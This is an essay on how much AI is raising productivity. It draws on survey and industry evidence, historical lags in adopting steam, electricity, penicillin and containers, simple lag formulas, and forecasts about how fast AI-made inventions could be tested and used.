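AI users avoid high fixed costs partly because suppliers pay those costs. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe a sharp rise in investment in data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Demand for memory chips and other components has pushed up prices enough to raise overall inflation. If demand for AI keeps outpacing data-centre construction, physical shortages could delay users even though they build nothing themselves.

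### American productivity since 2022

US labour productivity outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, so the year-on-year figure is a better guide.

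Syverson puts productivity growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s and nearly 3% in 1995–2004. The acceleration began before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small. After the pandemic, Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses more often, which could have raised productivity. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, but thinks it may be contributing now.

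Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, also judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement comes mostly from earlier causes. They still think large and lasting effects are likely in the future.

If AI were already an important cause of faster productivity growth, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most. Syverson compared sectors' contributions to national productivity growth in 2007–19 and 2019–25. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors with more AI, but the pattern was weak enough to be chance. Retailing weakens the pattern most, because its productivity accelerated sharply with little AI. Excluding retailing makes the pattern more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against relying on a result that depends on leaving out a sector that doesn't fit.

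The time workers report saving with AI gives a rough upper limit on how much their use of it has raised productivity. If they had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 2.2% by mid-2026, or roughly 0.6% a year since ChatGPT's release. That is close to the full 0.7-percentage-point increase in annual productivity growth. But workers may overestimate the time they save or take longer breaks with some of it.

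### What executives report

Executives have noticed much smaller gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, and the share among American firms was 78%. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

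Of the executives, 89% saw no effect on their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. The gap between this and the workers' estimate probably has several causes. The executives answered earlier, mostly ran firms that the survey of American workers didn't cover, and might not notice a few minutes saved. But more of them should have seen an effect if the saved time had led to much more output.

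The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3%, or about 0.8% a year. Even if they are right, the effect could be hard to see in the national figures, because adding 0.8 percentage points to the 1.5% annual growth of the 2010s would give about the growth rate the United States already has.

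Evidence on jobs is also mixed. Carollo and colleagues report some effect on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small effects overall. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find that larger companies expect AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expect modest increases.

### Early losses in American factories

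Older forms of AI have been in use long enough to show what happens after a firm adopts them. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied factories that used AI for tasks such as inspecting products, scheduling production and predicting machine failures. Its main source was a compulsory Census Bureau survey for 2021, in which about 23% of plants reported using AI. The researchers scored each plant on how many kinds of AI it used and in how many areas of its work, and measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in this score.

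They estimated the early effect in three ways:

- Among plants with similar equipment, management, size and other technology, those that used more AI had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP).
- Among firms followed from 2012 to 2017, TFP fell by about 2% in those that took up more AI, relative to other firms.
- The third method used managers' answers about what held back AI at their plants. Those who did not mention a lack of AI expertise used more AI. If the answer affects productivity only through AI use, the extra AI lowered TFP by 44%.

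McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% only to plants that were on the margin of adopting AI, about 3% of the sample. Even for those plants the figure is doubtful. Only 12% of managers mentioned a lack of expertise, and a manager who had never considered AI would have had little reason to. Those who did may have run more ambitious and more productive plants, which would make AI look harmful. In two groups of plants where mentioning a lack of expertise did not predict AI use, it did not predict productivity either. This is some evidence against the objection, but the two smaller estimates are still more believable.

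Over the next four years, sales, employment and labour productivity grew faster at manufacturers that used AI by 2017 than at other manufacturers. At younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity. This comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, so it leaves out any that closed partly because of their early losses. It also cannot show when the gains made up for the losses.

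These factories' losses seem to have been real, although the initial dip in the productivity J-curve is partly a statistical error. Unfinished goods piled up, and plants bought more robots and employed fewer people. Plants at least 25 years old did worst. Many of them gave up practices that had worked well, such as reviewing production figures with ordinary employees, and this could explain about half of their lost productivity.

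These results may not apply to chatbots, because all the AI in the study predates ChatGPT and much of it had to fit into a production line. An office worker can use a chatbot to draft letters without disrupting anyone else. A firm that hands a whole process to AI might face losses more like the factories' losses.

### How large the effect will be

Baily and colleagues think generative AI has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Its use is spreading, it has prompted further inventions such as programming assistants, and the underlying models keep improving. Researchers halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Baily and colleagues therefore expect a noteworthy rise in productivity, but are unsure of its size and timing because firms will have to reorganise. They add that gains from older digital technology may be fading, in which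 case AI would have to make up for that loss before it could raise growth above its recent rate.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) expects AI to raise productivity growth less than computers did around 2000. A spreadsheet does arithmetic reliably, but AI can make plausible mistakes, so someone who knows the subject has to check its work. Frey calls this checking a "verification tax". If a report takes two hours to write without AI, but AI drafts it in five minutes and checking takes an hour, the worker saves 55 minutes. Doubling the AI's speed would save less than three more minutes, while cutting the checking to 20 minutes would save another 40.

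Frey cites a study in which AI made customer support workers 14% more productive, and a trial in which it made experienced programmers 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, and Carollo and colleagues note that newer models can complete much longer programming tasks, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. Frey's argument depends more on whether the need for human checking shrinks as models improve. Automatic tests can check much of a program, but there is no similar test for legal advice.

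Others think AI could transform growth within years. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle discusses scenarios from the AI company Anthropic. The economy grows by 5.4% a year in the "substantial" scenario and by 15.4% in the "extreme" one, which is fast enough to double in five years. Coyle objects that a technology's share of the economy shrinks as it becomes cheap. Electricity generation is only about 2% of British output, although almost everything depends on it. On this view, growth will increasingly depend on what AI does not make abundant.

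The next few years could help show which of these views is right. National productivity growth well above 3% a year for several years would support those who expect a transformation, especially if output rose while employment in office jobs fell. Anthropic's extreme scenario includes 18% unemployment among office workers. Frey's view would gain support if the time AI saves stayed near 2% of working hours despite better models, or if the gains came mainly in work that is easy to check. Widespread use of AI by medical secretaries without lengthy checking would count against it.

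Slow national growth alone would not prove Baily and colleagues wrong, because Syverson estimates that a J-curve can hide gains for more than a decade. Firms' own records should provide an earlier test. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, firms that redesigned their work around AI in 2024 or 2025 should be pulling ahead of similar firms by the end of the decade, as the early adopters in manufacturing did within four years.

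## Which past delays were caused by missing knowledge and which were not

One way to sort the causes of a delay is to imagine sending a document back in time. If the right fact, design or method would have shortened the wait, the cause was missing knowledge. Plans for a better boiler, sent to 1800, would probably have brought steam into Lancashire's cotton mills sooner. A better recipe would have done little for American margarine, because its makers already had a good one and the obstacle was a tax.

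The table applies this test to thirteen cases. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these shares.

| Case | Informational | Physical | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Large: early engines burned too much coal | Some: railways and ships took years to build | Little: few laws stood in buyers' way |
| Steam in American mills | Some: makers had yet to build cheap engines | Large: small mills had to grow, and old dams to wear out or close | Little: owners could choose freely |
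| Power-loom weaving | Some: better looms came later | Large: weavers needed months of practice | Some: few workers stayed long enough to repay training |
| French spinning mills | Large: nobody knew the best layout | Some: owners had to replace bad buildings | Some: Britain banned machinery exports |
| Ribbon loom in Germany | Little: the loom already worked | Little: Basel soon had looms | Large: guilds and imperial bans |
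| Threshing machines in southern England | Some: early models were unreliable | Little: farms needed no rebuilding | Large: riots |
| Margarine in America | Little: the recipe dated from 1869 | Little: factories could already make it | Large: taxes and bans on yellow dye |
| Automatic telephone exchanges | Some: early switches saved no money | Large: thousands of exchanges to replace | Some: AT&T had organised its work around operators |
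| Electric motors in American factories | Some: machines and layouts needed redesign | Large: power stations, lines and new plants | Some: town regulation held back regional networks |
| Synthetic ammonia | Some: a catalyst, then short crops | Large: fertiliser plants and years of breeding | Some: wars diverted ammonia to explosives |
| Penicillin | Large: for ten years nobody knew it could cure | Some: growing mould and building plants | Little: the wartime government removed most obstacles |
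| Container shipping | Little: workable boxes existed early | Large: ships, cranes and ports | Large: standards, freight rules and unions |
| Computers in American firms | Some: firms had to learn how to reorganise | Some: the stock of computers was small at first | Some: management changed slowly |

Missing knowledge was a large cause in only three of the thirteen cases. In several others, the users knew enough but the makers did not. American mill owners understood steam engines, but engine makers had not yet found ways to build them cheaply. A high price can itself have informational, physical or institutional causes, so it is not a fourth kind of cause. Electricity was expensive in 1900 largely for a physical reason: companies had not yet built large power stations and long transmission lines.

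Some delays had none of these causes. Farmers with plenty of land had little need for synthetic fertiliser, and low wages in southern England gave farmers less reason to thresh by machine. These delays lengthen the measured lag, but people lost little by waiting.

### Skills, layouts, standards and seeds

A weaver's skill was a kind of knowledge, but weavers could gain it only through months of practice, so the table counts this delay as physical. The delay was also partly institutional, because Bessen found that company policies and social institutions were slow to change to allow longer training.

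Designing a spinning mill's layout came closer to being purely a problem of missing knowledge. A drawing of a good mill, sent to France in 1800, could have spared many owners a costly mistake. Such drawings were hard to find because, according to Juhász and colleagues, British manuals did not record the best practice until the 1830s. A British drawing would also not have suited France entirely, because French mills relied more on water power and were often in the countryside, where they could spread out over fewer floors.

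Learning the right layout also did not fix mills already built with the wrong one, so a delay that began with missing knowledge continued for a physical reason. Juhász and colleagues looked at places that had a single spinning mill in 1806. Only 13% of them still had a spinning mill around 1840, whereas 52.5% of places with a single metalworking plant still had one.

Disagreement among companies, rather than missing knowledge, delayed the container standard, although a technical standard looks like knowledge because it ends up as a document. If the companies had been given the finished 1970 standard in 1958, they would only have had one more design to argue about. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Simcoe links a slowdown in its work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who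 would gain as the internet became commercial.

Some technical standards are never agreed on. Eastern Japan's electricity alternates 50 times a second and western Japan's 60, although engineers have long known that a single frequency would be simpler. *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* attributes this to inconsistent government policy and finds that the split hindered a unified national grid.

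A new crop variety needs an idea and many harvests. Once breeders of short wheat had the idea and a short parent plant, they still had to cross that plant with local wheats and grow the offspring for several generations to find those that combined short stems with good yields. If this takes, say, eight generations, a breeder who grows one crop a year needs eight years, even if they make no mistakes.

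A document describing the idea would have saved only the years before the first cross, but a better method can shorten the years after it. Norman Borlaug grew two generations of wheat a year by moving seed between two parts of Mexico with different growing seasons. At that rate, eight generations take four years.

### What follower countries still had to wait for

Follower countries offer a rough test of these ratings. They could copy the know-how, so the delays they still faced should have been mostly physical and institutional.

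Britain's national grid was delayed even though its benefits were known. In 1918 a government report found that Britain had at least 600 separate electricity generators, and that larger, interconnected ones would cost customers much less, according to IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*. Parliament set up the Electricity Commissioners the next year, but opposition in the House of Lords left them weak. They could encourage suppliers to adopt common standards and coordinate production, but Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners* notes that they could not compel anyone.

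Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and Britain built most of the grid between 1929 and 1933. It therefore took about 15 years to get from diagnosing the problem to having a grid. The first eight years were spent mainly on politics and the other seven on planning and building. Missing knowledge explains little of this delay, because the United States and north-east England already had regional networks.

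How quickly British factories then caught up depends on the measure. David and Wright say that by the end of the 1930s, electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American. They credit this to Britain having followed the United States, so it did not have to repeat American mistakes.

Ristuccia and Solomou dispute this in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014), using data on electricity consumption per factory worker in five countries. For most of the period between the wars, American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones. Ristuccia and Solomou acknowledge that both claims can be true if British factories adopted electricity widely but used it less intensively.

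By their figures, Britain, France, Germany and Japan used about as much electricity per worker in the early 1920s as the United States had around 1907. By the mid-1930s they had reached the American level of 1920. This increase took them roughly as long as it had taken the United States, so on this measure knowing how to use electricity saved them little time.

The countries that electrified after the United States went through the Depression while doing so, and British manufacturers paid about 50% more for electricity in the mid-1930s than American ones did. With cheaper power, these countries might have electrified faster than the United States had.

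Britain also gained less from electrification than the United States did. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6% before the First World War but far below the American rate of over 5% in the 1920s. Across 108 British industries in 1930–35, Ristuccia and Solomou found only a weak correlation (0.22) between growth in electricity per worker and growth in labour productivity. David and Wright suggest that American high schools gave factories a better supply of workers who could readily learn new routines. Britain could copy the motors much faster than it could educate such a workforce.

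Japan skipped much of the age of steam. Its first steam-powered factories date from the 1860s, and steam still supplied about 75% of its horsepower in 1910. By 1930 electric motors supplied 80%. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) draws on the economist Ryoshin Minami's finding that the switch to electric motors was by then more complete in Japan than in the United States, although Japan had relied entirely on borrowed technology.

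However, Japan did not switch to motors much faster than the United States. Motors' share of power capacity in American factories rose from 25% to 78% between 1909 and 1929, which is close to the change in Japan over nearly the same years. Japan saved time mainly because many of its workshops had never bought a steam engine.

Japanese spinning mills also used group drive until the mid-1920s. Unit drive was known by then, but a 1923 study of Japanese mills found that its equipment cost 10 to 27% more than equipment for group drive. Unit drive spread more widely once Japanese firms were making more small motors. This supports the view that American factories had kept group drive more because of cost than ignorance.

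### Why the test is imperfect

Followers buy better and cheaper equipment than the pioneers had, so they can finish the physical work sooner. *Connecting to Electricity* (Kotani, 2025) cites an estimate that the yearly cost of a 50-horsepower steam engine, including its purchase, was three to four times an unskilled worker's annual wage, compared with 2% of that wage for an equivalent electric motor. A Japanese writer said in 1916 that a factory with motors could fit into less than a tenth of the space. Japan's short wait therefore does not show that American factories could have electrified as quickly in 1890 if they had known how.

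The test can also go wrong in the other direction, because followers often cannot get the knowledge. For *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese lacked words for much of the new technology, so translators first needed a vocabulary. The Japanese government produced technical dictionaries and paid for translations, and by 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

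Japan's industrial exports began to grow rapidly at about the same time. In 1883, 25 years after the country opened to free trade, about 80% of its exports were still primary products such as raw materials. Manufacturing's share had tripled by 1896.

To check whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's technical manuals matched that of British patents. A close match suggests that the industry had more to learn from British inventions. In Japan, productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster in industries whose match was one standard deviation closer. The pattern appeared only after the translations, and most regions without such books did not show it. Other reforms could have contributed, and Juhász and colleagues do not claim that books were enough on their own. But part of Japan's delay seems to have come from a lack of access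 to knowledge that already existed in Europe.

### How much faster research shortens a lag

Suppose a lag of L years consists of steps that follow one another, and a share f of it is informational. If people find the missing knowledge s times as fast, the new lag is

L' = L(1 − f + f/s)

With L = 40, f = 0.3 and s = 10, the informational part falls from 12 years to 1.2. The other 28 years don't change, so the total lag falls only to 29.2 years. Making research a hundred times as fast would save only about one more year. Computer scientists use the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

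The table shows what remains of a 40-year lag.

| Informational share | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 years | 36.4 | 36 |
| 30% | 34 | 29.2 | 28 |
| 60% | 28 | 18.4 | 16 |
| 90% | 22 | 7.6 | 4 |

Penicillin reached mass production about 16 years after its discovery, including the ten idle years. If those ten years had passed ten times as fast, the total would have been seven years. Faster research would have saved almost no time on Britain's grid, because missing knowledge caused almost none of the delay.

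The share of a delay caused by missing knowledge depends heavily on when you start counting. For Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, it was less than 1% counting from the release of the virus's genome, but it would be far larger counting from the first research on messenger RNA.

The formula also assumes that the informational part consists only of thinking. Often people learn by building something and testing it, as the French mill owners did. Suppose the 12 informational years consist of ten rounds, each with about ten weeks (0.2 years) of thought and a year of testing. Thinking ten times as fast would cut the total only to 10.2 years. Better judgement about what to test would help more. If people needed four rounds instead of ten, they would finish in 4.8 years without thinking any faster.

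### Parallel steps and steps that disappear

When research and building go on at the same time, the longer of the two sets the lag:

L' = the larger of B and R/s

When building and research happen at the same time, the lag is as long as the slower of the two. If building takes 28 years and research takes 12, the lag is 28 years, and faster research does not shorten it. If research takes 28 years and building takes 12, making research ten times as fast cuts the lag from 28 years to only 12, because building still takes that long.

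Overlapping the steps can save more time than speeding up research. In the 40-year example, doing the 12 years of research alongside the 28 years of building would save 12 years, while making research ten times as fast would save 10.8. But people then have to build before they know what works. American penicillin makers could do this during the war because the government bore much of the risk.

The formula is most misleading when new knowledge removes physical work. If r is the share of the original lag that people no longer have to spend on building, replacing, growing or testing, then

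L' = L(1 − f − r + f/s)

In the 40-year example, the lag falls to 17.2 years if research goes ten times faster and 12 years of physical work are also removed (r = 0.3). Corn steep liquor removed physical work in this way. It let penicillin makers get the same amount of the drug from a tenth as much broth, so they didn't have to build many extra tanks.

Sometimes a new technology only moves the physical work elsewhere. A Japanese workshop that bought electricity did not need a steam engine, but someone first had to build a power line to it. In Kotani's data, the share of Japanese municipalities with an electricity supply rose from 4% in 1909 to 93% in 1924, so workshops in many places waited up to 15 years for the grid.

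## Whether inventions made by AI would wait as long

Even if AI had designed a better motor, Japanese workshops would have waited just as long for power lines. But AI could also produce many of the other inventions that a new technology needs, and it might make testing and building faster. People disagree about how much of the old wait would remain.

The question is clearest for an AI that only does research. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes "STEM AI". For safety, developers would train it only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it learned little about people. It might design a better battery, but it would be badly suited to training factory workers or settling a dispute over a standard size.

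Economists measure the lag from the date of invention, so their figures would leave out part of the wait for physical inventions made by AI. A new program or proof counts as an invention as soon as a computer has run or checked it, but a battery design counts only when someone has built the battery and it works.

### Limits at each stage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. By invention they mean new AI methods, not things that AI invents. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use them. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, they use diffusion more narrowly than most economists do, to mean the changes to procedures, organisations,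 laws and norms that support adoption.

The table follows Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, which use slightly different names for the last two stages.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may not be reliable enough for real work |
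| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Slow adoption can also hold back the earlier stages. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

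A drug designed by AI would face these limits twice, because drug researchers would have to adopt the AI, and then doctors and patients would have to adopt the drug. The first adoption could take months and the second many years.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that were not holding up the work, because earlier technology had already made them fast. The steps that cause delay tend to involve regulation or other outside constraints. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also think competition can cancel out the gains. If AI lets every laboratory write twice as many grant applications for the same pool of funding, science as a whole gains nothing.

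Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly, though they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat such delays as something people can work on. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still have to go through years of clinical trials. They therefore ask what prevents researchers from running more tests in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures. They also think some resistance to new technology is harmful, such as opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

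The case for long delays holds only if better AI cannot shorten or avoid the slow steps. The historical examples partly support this, since missing knowledge was rarely a large cause of delay. But in all of them, people also had to produce the complementary inventions, often over decades. If AI produced those too, the past would be a less reliable guide to future delays.

### Inventions that speed up invention

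*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of invention. The light bulb made workplaces more productive as it spread, but once nearly every workplace had electric light, it stopped adding to growth. The dynamo had a longer effect because it led to other inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope improved research itself. Economists call a tool like this an *invention in the method of invention*, and it can keep productivity growing faster for as long as it makes research cheaper.

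Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They describe four ways it could help researchers:

- **Observation:** it can fill in missing data or sharpen a blurred image of a galaxy.
- **Analysis:** it can find patterns in large collections of text.
- **Organisation:** a "digital twin", or computer model of a real object or process, can let a smaller team do the work.
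- **Communication:** it can draft grant applications and literature reviews.

An older form of AI, machine learning, has already reduced the number of physical experiments needed to study new metal alloys.

Most of their evidence shows that researchers use AI, not that they discover more with it. For example, about 60 public companies a quarter began mentioning AI in connection with research in 2023. The evidence also leaves open whether AI saves time on writing once people have checked the result. Mathematics now offers better evidence. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes hundreds of important results from AI, including the solution in 88 hours of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

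AI could increase the number of inventions without shortening the wait for each one. Suppose each year's inventions add 1% to productivity after 20 years. If AI triples the number of equally useful inventions made each year from 2027, productivity still grows by 1% a year until 2047, and then by 3%. If AI also cuts the wait for new inventions to 10 years, growth rises in 2037 instead. It is then 4% a year for a decade, because older inventions are still taking effect alongside the new ones.

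Baily and colleagues note that the surge in productivity from information technology came roughly fifty years after the transistor, and they do not assume a shorter wait with AI.

### How AI could shorten the wait

AI might supply the complementary inventions along with the original one. BASF was rich enough to work on the hydrogen, the catalyst and the reactor for synthetic ammonia at the same time. AI could let a small firm do the same, though someone would still have to test the catalysts and build the reactor.

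AI could also shorten the wait for usable instructions. Japan's translators first needed a technical vocabulary, but AI can translate a manual in minutes and answer a mechanic's questions about it. AI would help less with skills that take long practice, such as power-loom weaving.

AI could also look for designs that fit existing equipment, an advantage that helped 4G mobile networks spread quickly. But such designs, though quicker to install, may be less productive. North Carolina cotton mills that kept steam or water power alongside electricity produced less per worker than all-electric mills.

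Building is harder to speed up with information alone. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that AI could speed it up in stages, first by directing human workers and later by having robots replace them. Forethought estimates that fully automated factories could then build enough robots and factories to double their own number in about a year.

Even automated factories that doubled their capacity every year would need ten years to match the world's existing industrial capacity if they started with a thousandth of it. A year later, they would have twice as much. The argument also requires robots that can do nearly all physical work. In late 2026, even robots that fold laundry at human speed were still only forecast for the following year. Robots also would not shorten the wait for wheat to ripen or for neighbours to accept a power line.

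### Amodei's forecast for medicine

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic. It suggests that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Kapoor and colleagues link to the essay as an example of a view that often ignores obstacles outside AI. That criticism is unfair to Amodei, who lists several such obstacles: experiments take time, data may be scarce, some systems are too complex to predict, laws and habits restrict what people can do, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects these limits to slow AI at first, but thinks AI will gradually find ways around some of them.

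His argument about clinical trials can be made more precise. Amodei thinks many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, which makes their benefit hard to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients a trial needs is

patients in each group = 16 × (s / d)²

Here d is the average improvement from the drug, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect. Doubling the benefit cuts the number of patients needed by three-quarters. If s is 16 points of blood pressure, for example, a drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 points needs 256 patients in each group, while one that lowers it by 8 points needs 64.

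Better drugs could therefore make trials smaller and cheaper, and quicker when recruiting patients is the main delay. But to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the result. Detecting rare side effects also requires many patients, however well the drug works. And even for a highly effective vaccine, such as Moderna's, a trial cannot show that it works until enough volunteers catch the disease.

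The forecast is most plausible for diseases where researchers can measure a large benefit quickly, as they could with penicillin. It is less plausible for diseases that develop over decades, such as dementia, unless AI also finds a reliable early test.

### Software proofs and an unknown enzyme

Two AI results from 2026 show how much the remaining wait can vary. In October, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that programmers reuse in their own programs. Earlier, verifying one small kernel, the core of an operating system, had taken 20 person-years.

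Programmers could use these results at once because they already had the libraries and did not have to buy equipment or learn a new method. But some proofs covered only certain test programs and inputs up to a set size, and where Claude had fixed a bug before proving the code safe, users still had to install the corrected version.

The other result was in biology. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. In early October, nobody knew what the system did. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) also reports a dispute over credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work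 that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

A few weeks is too short a time to judge whether or when the enzyme system will become useful. The history of CRISPR gives some idea of the steps involved. Japanese researchers noticed its unusual repeated DNA in 1987. Experiments published in 2007 showed that it protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 scientists showed how to use it to cut chosen DNA. Regulators first approved a medicine based on it in 2023.

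The first 25 of those 36 years were largely a wait for knowledge, like penicillin's idle decade. AI could plausibly have shortened that wait by searching databases and suggesting which experiments to run. The last 11 years included developing a treatment and testing it in patients, so AI would probably have saved less time there.

Neither example settles the argument. The software proofs suited AI unusually well because both the invention and its test took place on a computer. The enzyme system was only a discovery, so the lag that economists would measure had not yet begun.

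### When inventions outnumber tests

If AI produces inventions much faster than people can test and build them, the average wait could grow. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and researchers propose 100. AI then raises the number of proposals to 300 a year, and hospitals test them in the order they arrive. After five years, 1,000 drugs are waiting, and the next one would wait ten years for a trial.

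However, hospitals do not have to test drugs in the order they are proposed. Suppose one in ten drugs used to pass its trials. If AI picks better candidates from the 300 and two in ten pass, patients get 20 new drugs a year instead of 10, without any extra trials. Most proposals never reach a hospital, which makes the average wait look very long, but patients are better off. The benefit depends on how well AI chooses drugs as well as how many it proposes.

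Choosing well requires good evidence, which often comes from earlier experiments. BASF had to test so many catalysts because nobody could predict which mixture would work. If AI can learn to make such predictions from existing data, it saves physical work as well as research time. But if the data do not exist, laboratories must first produce them, and that work becomes the source of delay.

Testing capacity can also grow. Governments could pay for more trials, much as the American government helped pay for penicillin plants, and automated laboratories could run overnight. But some tests compete for things that money cannot easily supply, such as patients with a rare disease.

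Delays could occur even in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build a factory. A checked proof still has to interest someone, and people can read only so many. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) describes a future in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics, yet mathematical progress stalls. He presents this as a future to avoid and does not predict it.

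### Patel and Erdil on timing

How soon any of this matters depends partly on how quickly AI improves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI helped with research.

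Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which AI has done best. Researchers can try many ideas and measure whether each one improves a model. One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because some of its main ideas were already known. If Douglas is right, those two years were a purely informational delay of the kind AI could remove.

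Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower path. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up that dramatically within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of such a speed-up above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Erdil doubts Patel's forecast because of physical limits. The forecast requires AI to keep finding much better ways of using roughly the same computers and data, through many rounds of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify confidence. If each round needs more chips or new data from the world, progress would slow to the speed at which people can build data centres and collect data.

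Kapoor and colleagues provide some evidence for Erdil's view. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including video editing. He replies that AI only has to be good at AI research first, because better research would improve its other abilities. The rejected papers weaken this reply if AI research needs open-ended judgement, but not if measurable improvements are enough.

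These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how soon people will use its inventions. If Patel is right, large numbers of new drugs and materials could be waiting to be tested by the early 2030s. On Erdil's median estimate, hospitals, regulators and builders would have about ten years longer to prepare.
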